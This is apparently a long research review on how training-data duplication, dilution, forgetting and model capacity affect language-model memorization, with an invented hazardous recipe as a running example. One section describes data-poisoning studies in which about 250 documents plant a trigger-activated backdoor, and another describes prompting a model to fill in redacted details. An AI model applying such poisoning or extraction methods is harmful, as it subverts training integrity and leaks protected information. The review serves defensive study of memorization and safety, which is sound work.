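Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured the recovery of exact values instead of whole passages. The Pile contains emails from the energy company Enron, and the researchers generated 315,000 outputs from seven models that had trained on it, the largest with 6 billion parameters. They then checked which of the real email addresses and phone numbers appeared in at least one output:

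| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

If the number of occurrences caused these differences, a cap of about five copies would limit memorization nearly as well as keeping only one. That would help a developer who wants to keep some repetition for general competence.

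The flat part of the table is very different from the thousandfold rise that Kandpal and colleagues found between one copy and ten. Makhlouf and colleagues counted whether a value ever appeared, not how often. Some of their recoveries may also be guesses, because a model that knows the pattern first.last@enron.com can produce a real address without having stored it. Removing copies cannot reduce recoveries below the number produced by such guesses. Phone numbers are harder to guess, although numbers from the same office may share most of their digits. About 41% of the recovered phone numbers had occurred 13 times or fewer, compared with 17% of the recovered addresses. Most values that occurred this rarely were not recovered, but there were enough of them for the exceptions to account for these percentages.

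### Predicting memorization before training

If duplication were the main cause of memorization, counting copies should show which passages a model will memorize. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) tested this in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for one pass on text from six sources, using up to a million 128-token sequences from each. They set aside sequences the models could already recite, then tested whether a classifier could identify the newly memorized ones from measurements made before fine-tuning.

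Copy counts predicted memorization better for some kinds of text than for others. For Pythia 1.4B, copy counts combined with a measure of compressibility reached an AUC of 96% on chatbot conversations but only 68% on general web pages. Measures of how well the model already predicted each sequence reached 79% on conversations and 98% on web pages. The conversations contained many duplicates and templates, whereas the model memorized very little of the web text. If an obscure procedure resembles ordinary web text more than chat logs, its copy count alone may be a poor predictor of whether a model will memorize it.

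The main experiments excluded duplicates from the classifier's data, and the classifier still reached at least 90% on every source for Pythia when it used the full set of measurements. A developer could use such a classifier to remove risky passages regardless of how many times they are repeated. When the researchers deleted the 10% of sequences that the classifier ranked as riskiest and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B again, memorization fell from 3.72% to 1.87% on code and from 0.86% to 0.01% on mathematics. Deleting a random 10% made almost no difference. However, the method flags many harmless sequences. Of the 0.1% of web sequences ranked as riskiest for Pythia, only about 6% were memorized.

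Borkar and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size multiplied the memorized share by about 2.5 on conversations, 2.7 on code and 6.8 on web pages. This power law fitted better than the straight-line relation from the GPT-Neo tests. It is based on only five model sizes and on fine-tuning, so it may not hold for a model trained from scratch.

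### Why natural copies can mislead

Nearly all of these comparisons set passages with many copies against different passages with few. Text that people copy a great deal tends to be unusual in other ways. Licences, website code and standard notices, for example, are often simple or follow a template. In the T5 tests, passages with 138 to 158 copies were more extractable than passages with 159 to 196, but the researchers found that the first group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict. Many of the passages that the largest GPT-Neo model recited after only two or three copies were simple sequences, such as numbered lists of names in code.

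Predictability matters most when copies are few. Prashanth and colleagues found that low perplexity separated memorized from unmemorized passages best at around six copies, and hardly at all for heavily copied text. However, they measured perplexity after training, when memorization would itself have lowered it. Borkar and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring before fine-tuning, and they also found that models tend to memorize text they already predict well. This is mildly encouraging for the proposal. The weights in Marlow Brown are hard to predict, so a model may need more copies to memorize them than to memorize a licence.

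Near-duplicates distort the counts too. If 40 sites copy the Marlow Brown page exactly and 60 others change a word or two, an exact count gives 40 copies, although the model was trained on nearly the same recipe 100 times. If heavily copied pages usually have many near-duplicates, some of the effect that the curves attribute to exact copies comes from the near-duplicates, and removing only the exact copies will achieve less than the curves suggest. The curves can also understate the benefit of removing every version, because a page with one exact copy and 60 near-duplicates makes single-copy text look easier to memorize than it is, which flattens the curve.

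Testing for an exact match can also miss memorized text. The largest GPT-Neo model failed the test on a passage from a standard software licence that occurs 5,526 times in the Pile, because it got the layout slightly wrong. Another check of the GPT-Neo results found that, for passages with 100 copies, the model's output matched the expected continuation 15.8% of the time, but 32.6% of the outputs occurred somewhere in the training data, because the model had often recited a different version.

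Comparing a model with a second one can remove some of these errors. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares models trained further on a set of code with reference models that were not. The reference models also reproduced many of the functions nearly word for word, either because they had seen similar code elsewhere or because the code was predictable. Only 0.3% to 1.0% of the samples were reproduced by the further-trained model but not by the reference model.

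Wide quotation is harder to correct for, because a recipe that 40 sites copy probably also has more reviews, summaries and forum threads than a recipe on one site, and these may teach a model the same numbers. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) adds tokenization and prompt context to the factors that can affect recovery. To isolate the effect of copies, researchers have to vary only the number of copies of the same passage, which they can do by planting text in the training data.

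## Experiments that plant text a known number of times

Researchers plant text by choosing passages that do not occur in the training data, inserting a random number of copies of each, and training a model on the result. A canary is an artificial passage planted this way.

Such an experiment can show cause because the number of copies is drawn at random. Unlike natural copying, a random draw does not favour simple or famous text, so with enough passages, every group contains about the same mix of simple and difficult text. A large difference in memorization between groups must then come from the number of copies. The passages assigned zero copies provide the baseline of unseen text. Researchers can also balance the groups deliberately. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* used another model to score book excerpts for predictability, then balanced the scores across 12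 groups of 2,810 excerpts, with 1 to 128 exposures.

### The Hubble models

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained eight language models for experiments of this kind. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each of the four combinations of size and training length has one version with planted text and one without.

The planted text included 1,000-character passages from popular and obscure books, passages from recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, extracts from court cases, chat logs and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, using fewer of these counts for the smaller sets. Fewer items received the higher counts. For every item with 256 copies, about 10 appeared once and 28 did not appear. To keep the counts accurate, the researchers first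 removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted text from the training data. The models trained on the data only once, so the number of copies equals the number of exposures.

The planted text made up 0.08% of the smaller collection and 0.016% of the larger one, and it did not lower the models' general performance. Because each model was trained on many kinds of planted text, one kind could have affected how well the model memorized another. For example, the test questions could have affected memorization of the books. To check for this, the researchers trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one broad category of planted text. These gave the same results as the model with all three.

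### More copies and larger models

Membership inference gives the clearest figures on the effect of copies. The AUCs below measure how well the average log-probability per token separates planted items from similar items with zero copies. All four columns come from models trained on 500 billion tokens. The book passages are from obscure books.

| Copies | Books, 1B model | Books, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
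|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 53.9% | 50.6% | 53.8% |
| 4 | 50.4% | 55.6% | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 55.2% | 73.2% | 69.6% | 89.7% |
| 64 | 73.0% | 99.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Copies clearly cause memorization here, and the larger model needs fewer of them, scoring about as well with 16 as the smaller one does with 64. The scores for a single copy are close to guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model without planted text never saw these passages but still scored between 48.6% and 54.5% on the same groups of book passages, so 53.9% could easily be chance.

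The number of copies needed to detect memorization also depends on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability the model assigned to the text. When the model had to continue a 50-token prompt with the exact next 100 tokens, differences appeared only at 16 copies. A developer who used only the exact test might wrongly conclude that a cap of four copies prevents any memorization.

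People discuss widely copied text more, so natural copies make it hard to separate the effect of duplication from the effect of discussion. The planted books help with this. Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize popular books better than obscure ones, because other pages in the training data are more likely to mention the popular ones. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference, and the larger ones showed only a slight one. Discussion of a text may therefore do little to make a model memorize its wording, although it could still teach the model the content.

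A single copy did make models trained on 100 billion tokens more accurate on three of the planted test sets. The researchers scored two of these only by comparing the probabilities of ready-made answers, but in the third, a set of factual questions called PopQA, the model had to produce the answer itself. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) also planted test questions, and found in preliminary runs that one copy often raised accuracy by about one or two percentage points, which was within the margin of error. Deduplication to one copy can thus leave a model with a little of a text's content, which may be enough to reproduce a short answer.

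The models' gains were narrow, however. Training on some questions from a test mostly did not help with the others. The researchers also planted some items from one set of fill-in-the-blank questions in multiple-choice form, then tested the models on those items in the original fill-in-the-blank form. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

### How much the attacker already has

The invented biographies most resemble hazardous specifics, because each is a short document full of exact details. All of them follow the same template and give a person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a random identifier. Wei and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows part of a biography and wants the rest.

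With 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the missing facts with close to 100% accuracy if the attacker already had most of the biography. Accuracy was much lower if the attacker had only the person's name. In some of these tests the attacker picked the most likely of 10 or 15 candidate answers, and in others the model had to write the answer, which was harder.

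Success also varied by the kind of fact. Email addresses were easy to recover with every type of prompt. The random identifier most resembles an arbitrary quantity such as Marlow Brown's 1,263 °C. The model could produce the identifier when given the full preceding text, but when given only the name, it continued with a generic sentence. Wei and colleagues regard all these results as lower bounds, since better prompts might recover more.

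This pattern is partly reassuring, since an attacker who already has most of a procedure has less to gain, but the missing part may be the part they need. If a website publishes the Marlow Brown page with the firing temperatures blacked out, a reader can prompt the model with everything up to the gap. Sixteen copies of the uncensored page in the training data might be enough for the model to fill it in.

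### Dilution

Dilution leaves the number of copies alone and lowers the passage's share of the training data by adding other text:

share = (copies × tokens per copy) / total training tokens

Some Hubble models were trained on 100 billion tokens and others on 500 billion. Both training sets contained the same planted text, so it made up a fifth as large a share of the larger set. On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger set memorized less of the text planted the same number of times. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting such text with more training data, in addition to deduplicating it.

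By this formula, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens are the same share as 80 copies in 500 billion, or 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, the amount of text Meta used to train its Llama 3 models. The last case is far outside the tested range, which ended at 256 copies and 500 billion tokens. The experiment showed that adding text reduces memorization when the number of copies is fixed, but not that equal shares produce equal memorization.

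Those claims have very different implications for copy control. If memorization depended only on a text's share of the training data, 40 copies of Marlow Brown in 15 trillion tokens would have the same effect as about a quarter of a copy in 100 billion, and a developer of a large model would hardly need to remove any. If it depended only on the number of copies, the 40 would fall between Hubble's 16 and 64 copies, where memorization rises steeply.

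Dilution also requires that the added text contain no further copies. A developer who collects five times as many web pages may also collect five times as many copies of the recipe, which would leave its share unchanged.

Developers usually enlarge the model along with the data, and Bordt and colleagues tested what happens then. They planted test questions and measured how much more accurate a model was on them than on questions it had not seen. With the model fixed at 124 million parameters, dilution worked well. Twelve copies raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the model trained on about 5 billion tokens, and had no detectable effect at about 37 billion. The result was different when they kept the ratio at about 20 training tokens per parameter, which researchers call Chinchilla-optimal after the model that made it standard:

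| Parameters | Training tokens | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 5.9 points | 14.7 points |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 11.0 points | 25.2 points |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 15.6 points | 32.1 points |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 15.6 points | 30.3 points |

From the smallest model to the largest, each question's share of the training data fell by a factor of about 13, yet the gain from four copies more than doubled. The larger model's greater ability to memorize outweighed the dilution. Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which strengthens the effect of dilution. Llama 3 70B used more than ten times that ratio. The models in this experiment are also tiny by current standards, and choosing the right answer to a question requires much less memorization than reciting a page.

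*Apertus* (2025) reports on a family of open models whose developers planted book passages up to 128 times in the training data. The finished models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, reproduced these passages no better than unrelated text. This result can't be attributed to dilution alone, because the developers also used Goldfish loss, a training method that excludes some tokens of a text so that the model is never trained to predict them there. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), Goldfish loss greatly reduced reproduction of planted book passages. After 128 exposures, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, on an overlap measure where 1 is a perfect match, while models trained with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4.

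Goldfish loss may prevent memorization of novels better than memorization of recipes. The version in that study excluded 2% of tokens from the loss. If each of Marlow Brown's eight numbers is one token and the method picks tokens at random, the chance that it excludes none of the eight is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. The model could therefore fail to reproduce the full text even though it was trained to predict every number.

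### Forgetting and the order of the data

Dilution works partly because models forget. When sixteen copies of a text are spread over Hubble's smaller training set, they are about 3,000 training updates apart. In the larger set they are about 15,000 updates apart, which leaves more time for other text to overwrite what the model learned from each copy.

Wei and colleagues tested forgetting directly by training six further models with text planted during only part of training. The finished model had not memorized the text when all the copies came in the first quarter of training, but when they came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than the model trained with copies spread throughout. Checkpoints saved during training showed that memorization rose while the copies arrived, peaked after the last one, and then faded, even for text planted 256 times. All six models had only 1 billion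 parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, so larger models might retain more.

Bordt and colleagues saw similar fading. They planted questions up to 144 times early in a 124-million-parameter model's training, and the effect disappeared after the model trained on about 12 billion more tokens. In OLMo-7B, a larger open model, four copies planted partway through training raised accuracy by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they found the strongest effect for questions that recurred throughout training rather than near the end. The studies used different models and tests, and neither explains the disagreement.

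*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that a lot of memorization in the Pythia models happens early in training. The models could still have been forgetting, because the passages the paper examined occur naturally in the data, many of them more than five times, and later copies could have refreshed what the models learned from earlier ones.

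Wei and colleagues suggest placing sensitive data early in training. This suits personal records that a developer can identify but wants to keep. It is less useful for hazardous specifics, because a developer who can find a dangerous procedure to move it could delete it instead.

However, forgetting gives copy control an extra benefit. Suppose a model makes one pass over its data in random order. About ten of forty copies of Marlow Brown would fall in the last quarter of training, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 100,000. A single copy has a 75% chance of coming earlier, which would leave at least a quarter of the training in which the model could forget it.

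### Why 250 poisoned documents can be enough

Research on data poisoning seems to contradict dilution. In a poisoning attack, someone slips documents into the training data to change how the model behaves, often to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that what matters is the number of poisoned documents. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data.

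Researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. With 250 documents the attack worked at every model size, and with 100 it did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but this 22-fold difference barely affected the attack.

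Some of this fits the results of Bordt and colleagues, since the models grew along with the data and larger models learn from fewer examples. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also trained each of their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well.

A model can probably learn and retain a backdoor more easily than a passage. The 250 documents all follow one simple rule, that gibberish comes after the trigger, and the gibberish can be anything. To recite the Marlow Brown page, the model has to give a high probability to each token in a long, exact sequence, so a small amount of forgetting can break the recitation. The trigger also almost never appears in ordinary text, so later training does little to weaken the rule. The opening words of a recipe appear in many other documents that continue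 differently, and training on those can weaken the memorized version.

Further training on clean text did slowly weaken a second backdoor, which made a Pythia model switch from English to German.

The counts in the two experiments also conflict less than they seem to. In Hubble, passages with 256 copies had an AUC of almost 100% even in the larger collection. Dilution can make the most difference at lower counts, and the poisoning study tested nothing between 100 documents, which failed, and 250, which succeeded. The study therefore shows that dilution can't be relied on against a few hundred repetitions of something simple, but it provides little evidence about 5 or 40 copies of a complicated page. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

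A result that links harm to the share of poisoned data can be just as hard to interpret. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoned text worsens a model's predictions of clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

increase ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model's size and stage of training. But each fitted curve compares models that have processed about the same number of tokens. Doubling the share then also doubles the number of poisoned tokens, so the formula fits both accounts equally well. To separate them, researchers have to vary the total amount of text, as the Hubble and backdoor experiments did.

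### Which passages a model stores easily

The effect of copies varies by text and by model. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) studied this before Hubble existed, using a method that needs less compute. Huang, Yang and Potts took saved versions of Pythia models and continued training each one twice, once on its normal data and once with new passages inserted at fixed intervals. The difference between the two results shows the effect of the passages.

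A single exposure produced little memorization. After training on a 256-token passage once, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it, and fewer when the training batch was larger. The researchers also inspected rare passages that the ordinary Pythia model seemed to have memorized. About half were templates and another fifth were slight variants of other text, so they concluded that memorization after one exposure is probably an illusion.

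Better models memorized more text. Later checkpoints of a model reproduced longer stretches than earlier ones after the same number of exposures. A 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced more after 20 exposures than a 160-million-parameter model did after 40. Current models are far better than these, so the number of copies that was safe for Pythia is probably too high for them.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the text itself by randomly shuffling the tokens in their passages. In most cases the models memorized less of the shuffled text, which again suggests that Marlow Brown's numbers may take more copies to store than ordinary prose. But the larger Hubble models stored random identifiers, so a lack of pattern offers only limited protection.

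The prompt doesn't have to be exact either. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, Pythia-sized models could continue the first sentence of *Harry Potter* even when the prompt named the Weasleys instead of the Dursleys and worded the address differently. A potter who remembers the Marlow Brown page imperfectly might still get a model to continue it.

### From biographies to procedures

Hubble and the related experiments show that extra copies of a text cause a model to memorize it, including its arbitrary details. None of them planted a technical procedure, which differs from a biography in ways that affect the result.

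Wei and colleagues report success for single facts, so their figures could make a complete procedure look easier to recover than it is. A single fact from a biography, such as an email address, is useful on its own, but a recipe generally needs all its quantities and the right order of steps. If a model gave each of Marlow Brown's eight numbers correctly 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all eight right only 43% of the time.

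A model's general knowledge narrows the plausible values in a recipe but does not help it predict a random identifier, so the model may need fewer copies to learn the recipe's correct values than to learn the identifier.

The planted text was also unusually uniform. The biographies share one template, which gave the models a lot of practice with the format, and models trained on planted biographies were better at predicting even unplanted ones. A rare procedure may have no such set of similar documents. On the other hand, Wei and colleagues removed close matches from the training data, while a real procedure may come with altered copies and retellings. Those versions may matter too, because attackers could still recover facts from models trained on reworded biographies.

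Researchers could run a closer test by planting invented procedures, such as Marlow Brown, in the training data, each a random number of times. They would then prompt the model for each procedure by name, without quoting its text, and check every quantity and the order of the steps.

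## Theories of which text a model stores

Planting experiments show how many copies of a text one model needs to memorize it, but a developer has to choose a frequency cap before training the next model, which is usually larger. A theory of what models store could help the developer extrapolate from one to the other. Several such theories start from the fact that a model's fixed number of parameters can hold only a limited amount of information, far less than its training data contains.

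### How much a model can hold

Researchers measure this capacity in bits per parameter. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options, so a number with fifty equally likely values takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. If each of Marlow Brown's eight numbers has fifty equally likely values, together they take about 45 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models only on invented biographies. Each person's details came to about 48 bits, close to the figure for Marlow Brown. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and about 1 bit after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li count every statement of a fact as an exposure, even in new wording, so a single pass over the data can include many exposures to the same fact.

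At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined contain. It is also enough for about 310 million recipes like Marlow Brown, so a lack of room won't keep any particular recipe out of a model.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. For ordinary text x, they subtract whatever a reference model could predict from general patterns:

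memorized bits ≈ log₂ [P_model(x) / P_reference(x)]

The result counts as zero if the reference model predicts the text better than the trained model does. If the reference model spreads its probability evenly over fifty values for each of Marlow Brown's eight numbers, and the trained model is nearly certain of all of them, the trained model has memorized about 45 bits of the recipe.

The exact capacity depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment with random labels and got about 0.8. In all three experiments, though, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

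At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B can store about 250 billion bits. Spread evenly over its 15 trillion training tokens, that is less than one bit for every 50 tokens. But storing a 50-token passage exactly takes about 166 bits if a model that has never seen the passage has a perplexity of 10 on it. Since Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce a whole Harry Potter book, it must have stored some texts in great detail and most others hardly at all.

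Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text from which they had removed every repeated 64-token sequence. As they enlarged the training set, the extraction rate fell until it nearly matched the rate on unseen text. They conclude that every remaining successful extraction came from the model's general ability to predict text. This is encouraging for deduplication, but the models were small, the deduplication was more thorough than a developer could expect to achieve on the open web, and a few memorized passages may not noticeably change an average rate.

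What a model stores also depends on the rest of its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared no more than once in training. With 100 exposures per fact, the models' capacity for the original biographies fell by a factor of about 20. When the extra text instead repeated facts about only 1,000 people, capacity did not fall. Varied text therefore interferes with storing rare facts much more than repetitive text does. If this holds for real data, replacing duplicates with new text would both remove copies of rare details and make those details harder to store.

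### Why some facts get stored and others don't

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied this competition with invented biographies and ordinary web text. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, with a varying share taken from 320,000 biographies. The researchers gave it the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether it supplied the right fact:

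| Biographies' share of training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The model did little better than guessing (about 0.4%) until biographies made up nearly 30% of the training text, at which point each one accounted for about a millionth of it. Training for longer hardly helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times.

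Model size had a similar effect. With the share fixed, small models recalled almost nothing, but accuracy rose above 60% just above a certain model size.

Gu and colleagues explain these jumps by assuming that a well-trained model uses its capacity in whatever way most reduces its average prediction error. This is like packing a small bag with the items worth most for their weight.

Suppose a fraction f of all the model's predictions depend on a certain fact. Each bit of that fact the model stores lowers its average error, measured in bits, by f. The benefit of storing more about web text is less constant. The first bits go to very common patterns, such as basic grammar, and later ones to patterns that matter less often. The error on web text falls with capacity M roughly as

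error(M) = C + A / M^α

where C is the error that remains however large the model is, and A and α are positive constants. One more bit spent on web text therefore lowers the error by αA / M^(α+1), which shrinks as the model grows.

In a small model, a bit spent on web text lowers the error by more than f, so the model does best to store none of the fact. In a larger model, the useful web patterns that remain are rarer, and eventually a bit spent on the fact does more good. The frequency at which this happens is the threshold frequency:

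f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The biographies in the experiment all appeared equally often, so they became worth storing at about the same point, and accuracy jumped. Facts in real training data vary in frequency, so they would cross the threshold at different points, and a graph of everything the model knows could look smooth.

The theory helps explain why limiting repetition might spare general competence. A principle of glaze chemistry is useful in every text that relies on it, so its frequency is high even if nobody copies a page. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line from examples with different numbers, which suggests that methods also have thresholds. But f also counts every wording of a fact. If 40 copies and 10 paraphrases give Marlow Brown's temperatures, a cap of five copies still leaves 15 of the 50 texts.

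### Why a larger model needs a lower cap

Gu and colleagues tested the power law on 10,000 biographies with widely varying frequencies. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152. The theory had predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on how fast the error on web text fell as models grew.

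With the measured exponent, making a model ten times as large lowers the threshold by a factor of 10^1.152, or about 14. Suppose that a model with 1 billion parameters starts to store Marlow Brown's numbers at 40 copies. The threshold is a share of the training data, so the number of copies it represents in a larger model depends on whether the data grows too:

| Parameters | Threshold with the same training data | Threshold if the data grows in proportion |
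|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40 copies | 40 copies |
| 10 billion | 2.8 copies | 28 copies |
| 100 billion | 0.2 copies | 20 copies |

With the same training data, a cap of five copies would be safe for the smallest model but fail for the model with 10 billion parameters. At 100 billion parameters, even a single copy would be above the threshold. Increasing the training data in proportion to model size offsets most of this effect, provided that the new data contains no further copies. Even then, a cap of 30 copies would be safe for the smallest model but fail for the one with 10 billion parameters. This agrees with the planting experiments, in which Hubble's larger models memorized passages from fewer copies.

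These numbers illustrate the direction of the effect better than its size. The starting point of 40 copies is invented, and Gu and colleagues trained no model larger than 6.9 billion parameters. They tested recall of facts whose wording kept changing, so the threshold for reciting an exact page may differ. The theory also describes an ideally trained model, and real models may fall well short of that ideal.

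Gu and colleagues found a similar trend in released models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact occurs in training data, and found that larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects. But the slope varied between families. Their estimate of GPT-4's size from the overall trend had a 95% confidence interval of 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters. A developer who used such a curve to set a cap would need a very wide safety margin.

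Deduplication can even raise some facts above the threshold. In another experiment, biographies of 1.28 million people made up 20% of a 410-million-parameter model's training text, and the model recalled almost none of the facts. Gu and colleagues then removed half the people but kept the share at 20%, so the model trained on each remaining biography twice as often. It then recalled 37% of the facts in the original set. A developer who deduplicates technical text and then makes extra passes over the remainder to keep its share of training constant could have the same effect on a procedure that never had more than one copy.

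### When a single example is worth memorizing

Limited capacity favors ignoring rare facts, but *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason to memorize them. Its theory covers classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to examples, and sets no limit on capacity.

Suppose a classifier learns to name types of glaze from 50,000 labelled photographs. One photograph shows an unusual glaze, and nothing in the others would help the classifier guess its name. If the glaze is a fluke that will never appear again, memorizing its label is useless. But if about one in 50,000 future photographs shows this type, memorizing the label will help the classifier name the glaze in all of them. There is no way to tell which is the case from a single photograph, so the classifier has to memorize the flukes as well to reach the highest accuracy.

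Feldman counts a label as memorized if the classifier is much more likely to get it right when the example is in the training data than when it is missing. Failing to learn labels that appear only once has a cost:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples it gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a type that appears exactly once in the training data. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible types, where the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. A classifier that fails to learn them has an error rate on new cases about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible classifier.

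The argument assumes that rare types together make up a large part of the data and that the classifier isn't given their frequencies in advance. It also assumes that the classifier can't infer the rare labels from other examples, and that memorizing one example improves its predictions on similar ones. Feldman reports that a follow-up study of image classifiers, *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), supports the theory, because accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers removed the memorized examples from the training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites further support from language tasks but cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

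If the theory applies to language models, preventing them from storing anything rare would make them worse at rare but harmless tasks. But a label is much smaller than a passage, and a model can learn that a certain glaze is brown without storing the temperature of the kiln. Still, Feldman mentions later work showing that, for some kinds of data, a learner has to memorize information about whole examples.

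Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) prove in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that, for several simple classification problems, a learner must memorize less as the number of examples grows. By analogy, a model should need little memorization to learn general glaze chemistry, which many texts explain. Memorization helps most with details that appear in only one text. A frequency cap is meant to make a model lose such details of a hazardous procedure, but it would treat the correct dose of a rarely used medicine the same way.

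The two theories may apply to models of different sizes. In a small model, common patterns take up all the capacity, leaving none for rare facts. In a model so large that the threshold falls below one copy, capacity is no longer the limit, and Feldman's argument explains why the model would store details that occur only once.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Developers can also limit the influence of each example directly. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a model would probably have turned out much the same without any one training example. Let D₁ and D₂ be two sets of training data that differ by one example, and let S be any set of possible results. A training method A satisfies the guarantee if

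P(A(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D₂) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) describes the usual method, which limits how much each example can change the model in one training step and then adds random noise. The model can still learn a pattern found in many examples despite the noise.

This is close to a formal version of what copy control is meant to achieve. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained this way from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose such a model trains on one copy of Marlow Brown that fits within a sequence. If it had not trained on the recipe, its chance of getting all eight numbers right in one attempt would be 1 in 39 trillion. Training on that copy raises the chance to at most e² times that, plus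 δ, or about 1 in 9 billion. General knowledge of glazes could still help the model, because the guarantee limits only what this one copy adds.

The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. For k copies, ε grows to kε, and δ grows to as much as k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. With VaultGemma's settings, the limits are:

| Copies of the recipe | ε | Highest chance of all eight numbers in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
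| 1 | 2 | 1 in 9 billion |
| 5 | 10 | about 1 in 600,000 |
| 10 | 20 | about 7% |
| 40 | 80 | no limit |

These are upper limits, and the true chances may be far lower, but at 40 copies the limit is too high to rule anything out. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) raises the same problem for personal data, since one user may contribute thousands of examples and protecting each one separately is not enough. VaultGemma's guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate examples, and the model's developers sampled some documents up to seven times.

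Deduplication alone provides no such guarantee. It can reduce k to 1, but ordinary training has no proven ε, so there is no proven limit on how much that one copy can change the model. In Al Sahili and colleagues' test, one email was often enough for a model to learn a phone number. The two methods work best together, because deduplication keeps k low and private training limits the effect of each remaining copy. But every paraphrase that gives the same numbers still adds to k, because the model can learn the numbers from it too.

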